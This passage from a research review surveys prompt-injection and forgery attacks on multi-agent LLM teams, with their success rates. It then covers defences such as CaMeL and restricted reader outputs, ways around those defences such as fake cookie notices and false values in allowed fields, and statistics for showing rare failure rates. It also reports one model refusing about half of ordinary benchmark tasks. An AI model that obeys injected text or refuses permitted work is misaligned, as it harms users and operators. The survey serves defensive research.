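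Multiplying the two rates gives a rough estimate of how often an injected instruction gets through two agents in a row, because the attacks through messages appear to start from an agent that has already obeyed the attacker. If the first agent obeys a hostile document 43% of the time, and the next agent obeys the first one's message 31% of the time, both obey in about 13% of attempts.

*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates for a ten-agent pipeline, based on 1,080 attack runs on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. The paper calls prompt injection the most effective of its four attacks, at 61% to 72% depending on the model, but it gives rates of 76% to 86% for the other three: poisoned results and reviews, false signals that the plan was complete, and impostor agents.

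The ranking is hard to interpret because each attack has its own definition of success. An injection succeeds if it passes through at least two handoffs without any agent flagging it. A false completion signal succeeds if the team carries out less than half of its plan, and an impostor succeeds if later agents accept and forward its work. These success rates don't measure how often runs ended in a wrong answer. "Most effective" may refer to the damage, since injection reduced the accuracy of the final answers the most, compared with 80% without attacks. The pipeline recovered from fewer than 10% of successful injections, even though it included a reviewer, a critic and a validator.

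Bappy and colleagues conclude that success depends on how the agents are connected and hardly at all on the model. Their main evidence is that success rates vary more between attacks than between models, but this is weak evidence because the definitions of success vary too. Peters-Gill and colleagues found very large differences between models in teams whose agents were connected in the same way. They adapted AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection in office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, for an orchestrator with two to four subagents. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models with no added defence.

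| Model | Ordinary tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

Flash Lite's low rate may be due to incompetence, since an agent that can't book a hotel for the user probably can't carry out an attacker's instructions either. Fable 5 often refused ordinary tasks (52 of 97), perhaps because it associated the well-known test with attacks. Incompetence doesn't explain GPT-5.5's rate of zero, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that rate as immunity, because the benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model. They compared the benchmark with the original single-agent test only on tasks without an attack, which were about equally hard in both versions.

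In another study, injection mostly failed to spread. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, put three agents running on the small, old model Llama 3 8B into a group chat and gave one of them a secret. It leaked the secret in one run, and the other two agents did not repeat it. The researchers ran the test only three to five times, and an attack that works 45% of the time would still fail five times in a row in one case out of twenty.

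### One agent and a team given the same material

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team on questions about one person's email. They asked ten questions five times each, with one malicious email intended to make the system run a program that steals login keys. A single agent using GPT-4o ran the program in 2% to 4% of trials, while a team using GPT-4o ran it in 72% to 80%. The smaller GPT-4o-mini ran it more often than GPT-4o as a single agent (22% to 26%) but less often in a team (36% to 42%).

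Chang and colleagues suggest that each agent in the team saw too little. The agent that runs code received a program from a teammate, without the user's question or the email containing the program, and had no particular reason to refuse. This is plausible, but they also rewrote the attack for the team, so the new text may explain some of the increase.

The study also adds a step before *q*₁, because an agent has to find a malicious text before obeying it. In 11 standard document collections, searches for answers to natural questions never returned the malicious text in the top five results unless the researchers had tailored it to be found. When they had, the searches usually returned it in the top five.

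*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, giving the same files to single agents and teams in two commercial products. In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 directed subagents running the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol directed the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents answered 180 questions about invented facts, using a folder of files that included a genuine record and at least one forgery contradicting it. A careful reader could spot the forgeries because they were dated earlier than the records they supposedly corrected and lacked the reference number that every genuine record had.

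Injected instructions failed wherever Wang and Mannby tried them, but forged records, which contain no instructions, did cause errors. The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of a forgery.

| | Strong model alone | Weaker model alone | Strong model with weaker subagent | Strong model with equal subagent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one forged note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
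| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one forged note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did measurable harm here only when the subagent doing the reading was weaker than the orchestrator. Companies have a reason to delegate to weaker models, which can cost a tenth as much per token.

Wang and Mannby slightly overstate their case when they conclude that a team is only as safe as its weakest agent. With five forged documents, the team did much better than Haiku alone, so Opus must have stopped some of the errors. They also report that strong models reading the files themselves made only two errors in 1,080 trials, but that total leaves out the forgeries that fooled the strong models. GPT-5.6 Sol alone fell for one type in 172 of 180 cases. When Wang and Mannby removed the two giveaways from that type, both products failed almost every time, with or without subagents.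 The choice of reader matters for forgeries that a strong model catches and a weak one misses.

The orchestrators in these teams also had little chance to check the record themselves, because Wang and Mannby took away Opus's tools for opening files and told Sol to delegate. In a smaller test, they told an orchestrator to read the record directly, and it made no errors in 40 runs.

The subagents' reports were visible in Claude Code. When Opus read the five forged documents itself, it pointed out the missing provenance in all 180 runs. When Haiku subagents read them instead, their reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 runs. Opus then accepted the forged answer in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 where the report had left the problem out. A summary can thus weaken the warning signs while preserving the false claim. With the single forged note, though, mentioning the missing provenance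 made no clear difference.

Chance played a large part in which questions went wrong. With the single note in Claude Code, the team failed on only 5 of the 22 questions that Haiku had failed when working alone, and on 15 that Haiku had answered correctly. The failures look more random than shared, so a vote among separate readers might help. If three copies of Haiku each failed 12% of the time independently, their majority would fail 4% of the time. Against the five documents, where Haiku failed 76% of the time, the same vote would raise the failure rate to 85%.

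Wang and Mannby measured something close to *q*₂ in a simulated version of the task. An attacker persuaded a worker agent to accept a wrong answer, and the worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator that saw neither the attacker's argument nor the original record. Five strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 5, each served as the aggregator. They repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases, which puts *q*₂ at 0.99. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 cases, so they evidently could judge the claim when they had the record to check it against.

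In another simulated test, models accepted the same false report 85% of the time when it came as a subagent's result and 46% of the time when it came as a message from a fellow agent. A model that rejects a claim in a forged file may accept the same claim from its own subagent, so the successive-filters formula is too optimistic if its factors come from tests that give models hostile text directly.

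### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, and developers now publish success rates for repeated attempts on single agents. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded, compared with 57.1% when safeguards were in place. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

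If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would have been enough to reach 79%. The rate was no higher than that after 200 attempts, so they can't have been independent with the same chance of success. Some attacks probably worked quickly, while about a fifth had little chance however often the attacker tried. In terms of θ(x), the failures were partly random and partly fixed by the input. The many-entrances formula overestimates the risk in such a case because it treats every attempt as independent.

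Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) report in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that about 5% of attacks on GPT-5 succeeded when GPT-5 also wrote them, and 30% succeeded when the attacker had four independent attempts. These figures must count attempts differently, because four attempts with a 5% success rate each can't succeed more than 20% of the time. Even so, a single-attempt rate understates the danger from a persistent attacker. Qiao and colleagues likewise found that, in a small team with an orchestrator, a request for a subagent's secret key failed in all five runs but succeeded in three of five when they repeated it up to 15 times.

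Newer models resist injected instructions much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Willison discusses an assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts, but he still advises against using such agents where an attack could do irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

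These developers' figures are for a single model that reads hostile text directly. Opus 5 was also the orchestrator that accepted forged answers from Haiku in 75 of 180 cases, so a good score for the strongest model gives little assurance if a cheaper model reads the text.

### Whole documents and free text

Security amplification would require attacks on the group to be harder to find than attacks on one member. In Wang and Mannby's study, mixed teams were less secure: forgeries that almost never fooled Opus 5 alone often fooled a team that it led. Christiano's proposal uses copies of one agent, so teams with equally strong subagents are the more relevant comparison. Ordinary delegation in those teams did not amplify security either. The team was about as secure as a single agent in both products and slightly less secure in Wang and Mannby's own test system, with 11 errors in 540 trials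 compared with none for the single agent.

These studies do not test Christiano's proposal, meta-execution, which depends on agents exchanging messages so small and simple that few of them could be attacks. In all of the systems studied, at least one agent read an entire hostile text, and agents could send each other prose of any length. An attacker therefore had as many possible texts to try as against a single agent. The studies also mostly measure how often prepared attacks succeed, whereas Christiano's definition concerns how hard it is to find a successful attack. A test of the proposal would compare how many attempts an attacker needs against one agent and against a group of its copies.

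Some of the results point to a drawback of showing agents less. Wang and Mannby's aggregators went wrong because they lacked the original record. Chang and colleagues suspect that their code-running agent complied because it saw only the code. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* that a system is less robust when its orchestrator gives subagents only the smallest instructions, because the subagents can't see the harmful purpose behind them. William Saunders raised the same concern about meta-execution.

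## Keeping untrusted text away from the agent that decides

Some working systems restrict what agents can pass to one another, much as meta-execution would. Their designers assume that a hostile page may take over the model that reads it, so they keep what that model writes from reaching the model that chooses actions.

### A planner and a reader

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed building an assistant from two models. The planner takes the user's request and can use tools such as email. The reader handles web pages, messages and files, and has no tools. Willison assumed the reader could start acting against the user at any moment.

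An ordinary program, the controller, sits between the planner and the reader. To summarise the user's latest email, the planner tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as VAR1. The planner then asks for the reader's summary of VAR1, which the controller stores as VAR2. Finally, the planner tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user. The planner sees only the names, so an instruction hidden in the email can't change the plan.

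Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner undoes the protection. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) describes another gap, which Willison had missed.

In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner can lay out the steps without reading the notes: open them, extract the address and the name, fetch the document, and send it. But the agent that reads the notes has to find the address, and a line added to the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan correctly but sends the document to the attacker.

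### Checking where each value came from

Debenedetti and colleagues closed this gap with a system called CaMeL. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python before any model opens the notes. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an extension of the system, a special interpreter runs the program and tags every value with its source and the people who may read it.

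Values inherit these tags from their sources, so an address extracted from untrusted notes is untrusted too. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule for recipients, which is that a text may go only to people allowed to read all its sources. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a text based on both.

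Before each tool call, the interpreter runs code, called a policy, that allows or refuses the call based on the tags. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a policy that allows email to addresses the user trusts and prompts the user about any other. The table shows the effects that three lines in the meeting notes could have under such a policy combined with the rule for recipients.

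| Line added to the notes | Ordinary agent | Planner and reader | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to delete the user's files | May delete them | No effect, because the plan has no such step | No effect |
| A false address for Bob | May send the document to the attacker | May send the document to the attacker | Asks the user first |
| A claim that Bob wanted the salary list | May send Bob the salary list | May send Bob the salary list | Sends it if Bob may read it |

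CaMeL also relies on people to write and maintain the policies, and users who face many approval requests may start agreeing to all of them, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge.

### Security and tasks completed

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stops nearly every attack, but sources differ on how much it reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from defences of this kind at up to 30%.

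Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL in their teams, each with an orchestrator and subagents. The average attack success rate across five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. The attacks that still succeeded all resembled the paper's job-applicant example, in which one agent passed untrusted text to another as part of a request.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into a written instruction and a set of named values. The instruction must not depend on anything a tool returned, and everything else is passed as values that the receiving planner can't read. When the interpreter enforced this rule, no attack succeeded against any of the models.

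The protection made the teams less capable. On a separate set of industrial asset-management tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost an average of 13.4 points with CaMeL and another 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 had resisted every AgentDojo attack without CaMeL, so CaMeL could help it only against attacks stronger than those in the test.

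Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparisons miss a benefit of these defences because the undefended agent acts freely in them, whereas many real products ask the user before any consequential action. The paper therefore counts the AgentDojo tasks that agents running on o3-mini finished without any approval. An agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3%. FIDES, a two-model design from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), finished 50.1%, because it asks only when an action would break a policy. Kolluri and colleagues' own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1%. Its planner gets a description of the policies and can look for a plan that complies with them. The comparison assumes that users reject every malicious request, which favours the agent that asks most often.

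*AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoided the loss of capability by letting the main agent choose each step as results arrive. Separate workers make the tool calls and return only values in a format fixed beforehand. The system completed 64.4% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 63.5% for an undefended agent. Attacks succeeded 0.78% of the time, or 2.19% without the system's additional checks.

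Part of the benefit may come from not rereading hostile text. An ordinary agent keeps everything it has read in its context window and rereads it at each step. Wen and colleagues found that, in undefended four-step runs, injections succeeded 61% of the time if they arrived in the first step and 6% if they arrived in the third.

### Reports too short to hold an instruction

A planner that never learns what the reader found can't act on it. Willison's original proposal let the planner see the reader's answer only when the reader has to choose from a fixed list of categories, because ordinary code can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

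In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) built three assistants in which the agent that reads untrusted text may report numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from fixed lists, but no free text. Without this defense, attacks succeeded 32% of the time against the shopping assistant, 63% against the meeting scheduler and 99% against the bug fixer. No attacks succeeded against the restricted versions.

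The restricted shopping assistant and scheduler performed about as well as before. The bug fixer's success rate fell from 68.3% to 45.0%. Its planner received the type of bug to look for and where it might be, but not the reporter's description of the problem.

*L3M* (2026), which presents a system for running agents, limits what the deciding agent receives even further. An agent that sorts bug reports never opens them. Instead, a program gives each report to a new subagent that has no access to files or the network, and asks whether the report describes a fault in a particular component. The program reduces the reply to one of three fixed words, so a hostile report can change only which of those words the sorting agent receives.

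A report with *n* possible values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which limits how much an attacker who controls the reader can convey to the planner. The table gives this limit for the reports in these systems, with ordinary text for comparison.

| Report | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One of three fixed words | 3 | 1.6 |
| A one-hour slot between 8 am and 5 pm in a seven-day week | 63 | 6.0 |
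| Two scores from 0 to 10 for a product review | 121 | 6.9 |
| One of 52 kinds of bug and one of three sizes of repair | 156 | 7.3 |
| The place and role of one stretch of code, among 1,000 files of 1,000 lines | 4 billion | 32 |
| Any 100 lower-case letters and spaces | 27¹⁰⁰ | 475 |

The bug fixer's reader can list several stretches of code, and a list of five carries about 160 bits, well above the 100 bits at which Christiano no longer felt safe. His measure of complexity is not a count of possible values, but the practical difficulty is similar. A developer could test the planner on all 121 pairs of review scores, but could not test the bug fixer on every possible list of five stretches.

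Jacob and colleagues rely instead on the argument that numbers can't express a command. They also limit the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could encode text. A single integer with no upper limit could also encode text.

When a task needs the actual words on a page, the web agent in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) can receive an extract, but only if the user approves it.

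### False values in allowed fields

In the transport example, a planner could write a program that requests one number per city from the reader. The hidden line on the Lisbon page could not add a step to this program, but it could make the reader return €20 instead of the real fare. A range check would reject €0 but accept €20. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception.

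Their shopping assistant has some protection against this because it scores each review separately and uses the median score, which works like a vote among copies that have read different evidence. One hijacked review among many can hardly move the median, but the protection fails if an attacker can post about half of the reviews.

The rules that govern an action can leave similar gaps. In one AgentDojo task, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) explains that a plan with a single payment command can't make two payments, whatever the bill contains. A list of approved payees is weaker because it blocks payments to anyone not on it but allows a second payment to a listed company.

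False values can also determine which part of a plan runs. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Because the planner never sees the screen, its program needs a branch for each possible situation, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The reader reported a cookie notice, the program took the branch for closing one, and the click led to the attacker's site.

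Foerster and colleagues tried to catch such attacks by comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and by having a second model verify the reader's answer. Some forms of the fake notice defeated both checks. Small changes to an advertisement's pixels also got past them, even at a setting strict enough to raise false alarms often. A second model is a weak defence if the attacker can make the false answer look right to both models.

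### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Nobody can write a complete plan for "do everything on the list in Julia's email" before reading the email. Even where planning ahead is possible, it can take much more work. The average program for a computer-use task had 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues report that their system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved without the defence. The protected system solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31 on the first.

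AgentDojo hardly tests this weakness. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (2026). Web pages also contain instructions that an agent should follow, such as a request to log in before paying, but *AgentDyn* finds that benchmarks rarely include them. CaMeL's results on AgentDojo are therefore weak evidence of how it would do on tasks that require revising a plan or following such instructions.

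Kolluri and colleagues offer a compromise in Prudentia, whose planner may open an untrusted text but then needs approval for every later action with consequences. The planner can instead ask the user to vouch for the text first. For an email with ten tasks, the user then answers one question instead of ten, but has to notice any instruction that doesn't belong in the email.

### One cut or many

In both the two-model designs and meta-execution, an agent can direct work on a text while seeing only a label for it. The table lists the main differences.

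| | Planner and reader | Meta-execution |
|---|---|---|
| Who reads the untrusted text | One model reads all of it | Many copies each read a small piece |
| What limits the deciding agent's reading | Ordinary code blocks access to the text | A budget limits how much an agent can open |
| How often the design divides the work | Once, between planning and reading | Repeatedly, until the pieces are very simple |
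| What an attack on a reading agent can do | Falsify a value, but not add an action | Possibly corrupt the copy, if a piece that small can contain an attack |
| What the system loses | Plans that depend on the text | Skills that need the whole text, such as translating idioms |

CaMeL allows the model that reads untrusted text to fail, but prevents the failure from adding an action. This barrier holds however easily untrusted text can manipulate the models, provided that the code is correct. In the current code, the interpreter can treat a value as trusted even though untrusted text determined which branch set it. Peters-Gill and colleagues' version inherits this known flaw. Christiano instead designed meta-execution to keep every copy of the agent from failing. It has no comparable barrier and depends on the agents' judgement in asking narrow questions and splitting up the work safely.

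CaMeL does not amplify security in Christiano's sense. The model that reads untrusted text already has no tools, so repeating the separation between it and the agent that decides would not make unauthorised actions any harder to cause. AgentSys comes closer to repeated separation, since its workers can start workers of their own, but it divides the work by tool call instead of breaking the text into ever simpler pieces.

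Splitting the text could still help protect the reader's answers, which CaMeL leaves exposed. Copies of the reader that each saw a few words of the Lisbon page might be harder to fool than one model reading all of it, if they could still work out which number was the adult monthly fare. None of these designs splits text this way.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' results also bear on Christiano's premise that a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible, because they proved a similar premise false for CaMeL. Under mild assumptions about what users can request, untrusted text can change a team's plan even if every agent is secure on its own. Multi-CaMeL restored the security guarantee by changing the rules for messages between agents, without making any single agent harder to fool.

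## How a very small failure rate could be shown

Christiano designed reliability amplification for agents that already fail rarely, but most studies of agent teams have counted common failures. Testing whether a vote cuts a failure rate from 1% to 0.03% requires evidence about failures that hardly ever happen.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a team completes *n* test tasks without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* on each task, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives

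*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: no failures in *n* trials give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. A team with a higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

| Tasks without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
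| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Kim and colleagues used 20 to 100 tasks for each combination of model, benchmark and design. Even a perfect score could not have ruled out a failure rate of up to 14% with 20 tasks, or 3% with 100, at 95% confidence. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work on networks, plans a few hundred runs per setting to show that damage occurs less than 1% of the time. Fewer runs are enough if a lower confidence level is acceptable. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates agents trained by reinforcement learning, needs about 45 episodes without a failure to show a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence, compared with 59 at 95% confidence. A single failure in *n* tasks raises the upper bound at 95% confidence to about 4.7/*n*, so showing the same failure rate then takes over 50% more tasks.

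Repeating the same tasks can add less evidence than testing new ones. Rabanser and colleagues ran 26 customer-service tasks five times each. If an agent passed all 130 runs and its failures were random, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 2.3%. But if the agent always failed on certain inputs, repeating a task would add no information, so only the 26 different tasks would count and the bound would be 11%. The bound also depends on what counts as a trial. MAKER's million-step run supplied about a million error-free trials of a voted step but only one trial of the whole puzzle, so the bound for the whole puzzle is 95%.

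Large tests are affordable when the steps are small. At MAKER's projected cost of a third of a cent per voted step, three million steps would cost about $10,000. If a team's task costs a dollar, three million tasks cost $3 million, and someone also has to determine whether each result was right. Confirming the rate Christiano hoped for, one bad day in a billion, would take three billion days without a bad one, or more than eight years with a million groups working in parallel.

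### Independence that no test can confirm

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of at most one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With ten thousand copies running together, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

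They also considered extrapolating from the progress of debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six versions. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove about 17 bugs to reach one failure in a billion hours. Removing the last bug alone would take 42 years, even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and tests ran a thousand times faster.

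Testers can estimate a very small failure rate for a system that takes a majority vote among several versions of a program, provided the versions fail independently. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, which testers can measure, two or more will fail together three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system then fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in a given hour could be anything from zero to about 1%.

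To see why, write E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the failures of the three versions on one input. The vote fails with probability

P(E₁ and E₂) + P(E₁ and E₃) + P(E₂ and E₃) − 2P(E₁, E₂ and E₃).

If failures are independent, an engineer can calculate each joint probability by multiplying measured rates. Otherwise, the engineer has to measure the joint probabilities directly. None of them can exceed the failure rate of the whole system, so showing that they are small enough takes as much testing as measuring the whole system's failure rate directly.

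Even a long test can wrongly suggest that versions fail independently. In Butler and Finelli's example, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would then have a 92% chance of finding no joint failure. An engineer who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can disprove independence among programs that fail fairly often, but no feasible experiment can confirm it at the low failure rates that aircraft require. There is even less reason to assume independence among copies of one model than among programs written by different people.

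*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem that arises when the steps of a long task are tested separately. It considers evaluations of whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, so the rare event is success. Suppose the agent fails ten trials at each of four steps. If a failure sends it back to the start, these results show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is below 1% for up to 169 attempts at individual steps. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they support the same bound for only up to 10 attempts.

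Both results assume that no step is easier in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. A hidden condition can break this assumption. Suppose that in a fraction *r* of cases some condition makes every attempt succeed, and otherwise every attempt fails. Testing two steps separately will give a success rate of *r* for each, which suggests a rate of *r*² for both together, but the true rate is *r*. A page that misleads every agent in a team makes their failures coincide in the same way.

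### Forecasts from smaller samples

Other researchers try to predict rare failures from tests too small to contain them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each test query produces a given bad output, which is θ(x) for that behaviour. Even if no query has produced the output yet, some are more likely to do so than others.

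They found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest 1% of 1,000 queries have probabilities of at least 10^−6, and the riskiest 0.1% at least 10^−4. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst query in 100,000 would then produce the bad output about 1.7% of the time. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest scores in the test.

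Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones outside that range were off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is much easier to calculate than the chance that an agent does harm over a long task.

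Another method makes the failure more common and then corrects the estimate to account for this. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. A harmful answer that is a thousand times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in ten thousand. The method requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it on single answers from models that do no extended reasoning.

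*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour using only a model's answers. The method works in stages, first finding prompts that lead to fairly long answers, then searching near those for prompts that lead to longer ones. If one prompt in ten passes each of three stages, the event's probability is one in a thousand. This took as few as 200 evaluations, including for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the prompts came from an artificial distribution, so the results don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour. The method also requires behaviour that varies by degree, as answer length does, and an agent may delete a database without first doing anything milder that the search could detect.

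The evidence for much rarer events comes from very small models. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probability that a particular token would become the most likely output in models with one to four layers. These probabilities were between 10^−5 and 10^−9, and some existing methods often returned zero at these rates.

OpenAI has compared forecasts of how often a new model will misbehave with the rates seen after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, mainly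 because the simulation did not reproduce the real environment closely enough. They expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only at rates of about 30 in a million or higher. The forecasts excluded traffic from the coding agent Codex.

### When an attacker chooses the input

These estimates are all averages over some set of inputs, and an attacker doesn't have to draw from that set. Three million tests on ordinary inputs without a failure show that the average failure rate on such inputs is probably below one in a million. But an input that appears once in ten million ordinary inputs could still cause a failure every time, and an attacker who knows of it can send only that input.

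Finding such an input may not take much skill. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the most effective wording raised the model Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

Jones and colleagues assume that queries after release will resemble those in the test, but they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. Deliberate searches for attacks are closer to what an adversary does, but Eshra and colleagues point out that these searches find failures without measuring how common the failures are. A search that finds nothing may also reflect the searchers' skill as well as the system's reliability.

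### A complex channel and a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012) describes a way to support a claim of a low failure rate without testing the whole system enough to show that rate directly. Its starting point was the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system contains about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that it has no design faults.

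Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random input, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is *imperfect*, meaning that there is at least one input on which it fails. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. Even so, the pair fails with probability at most

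p_A × p_B.

The multiplication is sound because whether B is perfect does not depend on the input. Once p_A and p_B are known, seeing A fail on a particular input does not change the probability that B is perfect.

Multiplying two channels' failure rates is not a sound way to estimate how often both fail because, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, some inputs are harder than others. The probability that both fail is the product of their rates plus the covariance of θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), the probabilities that each channel fails on input x. If both channels fail on the same one input in a thousand, they fail together one time in a thousand, while multiplication would give one in a million.

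Littlewood and Rushby's worked example gives A a failure rate of 10^−3 and B a 1% chance of being imperfect. They add a probability *C* of 10^−5 for problems common to both channels, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. The bound is

10^−5 + (1 − 10^−5) × 10^−3 × 10^−2 ≈ 2 × 10^−5,

or about one failure in 50,000. By the rule of three, supporting that rate through tests of the pair alone would take some 150,000 clean trials, whereas A's rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Improving both channels to 10^−4 would cut the product to 10^−8, but the total would stay near 10^−5 because of *C*.

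The weakest number is the 1%, which is an assessor's degree of belief after studying B's design, proofs and tests. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience in assigning such probabilities. They also use a cautious value of *C* because beliefs about the two channels can depend on each other: an assessor who sees A fail may begin to doubt the requirements that B shares. Littlewood and Povyakalo instead "multiply the claims and add the doubts", so an assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10^−4 and 90% confident that p_B is below 10^−4 can be 85% confident that the pair's failure rate is below 10^−8.

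The bound of one in 50,000 is also an average over two possibilities. Leaving *C* aside, there is a 99% chance that the pair never fails and a 1% chance that it may fail as often as A alone. If a company installs the same simple channel in a million agent teams, a flaw in it affects all of them.

An attacker may find inputs on which A always fails. This raises p_A to 1 and leaves a much weaker bound of about 1% in the example, but the attacker can't raise it further by choosing inputs, because a perfect channel handles every input correctly.

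### What could check an agent team

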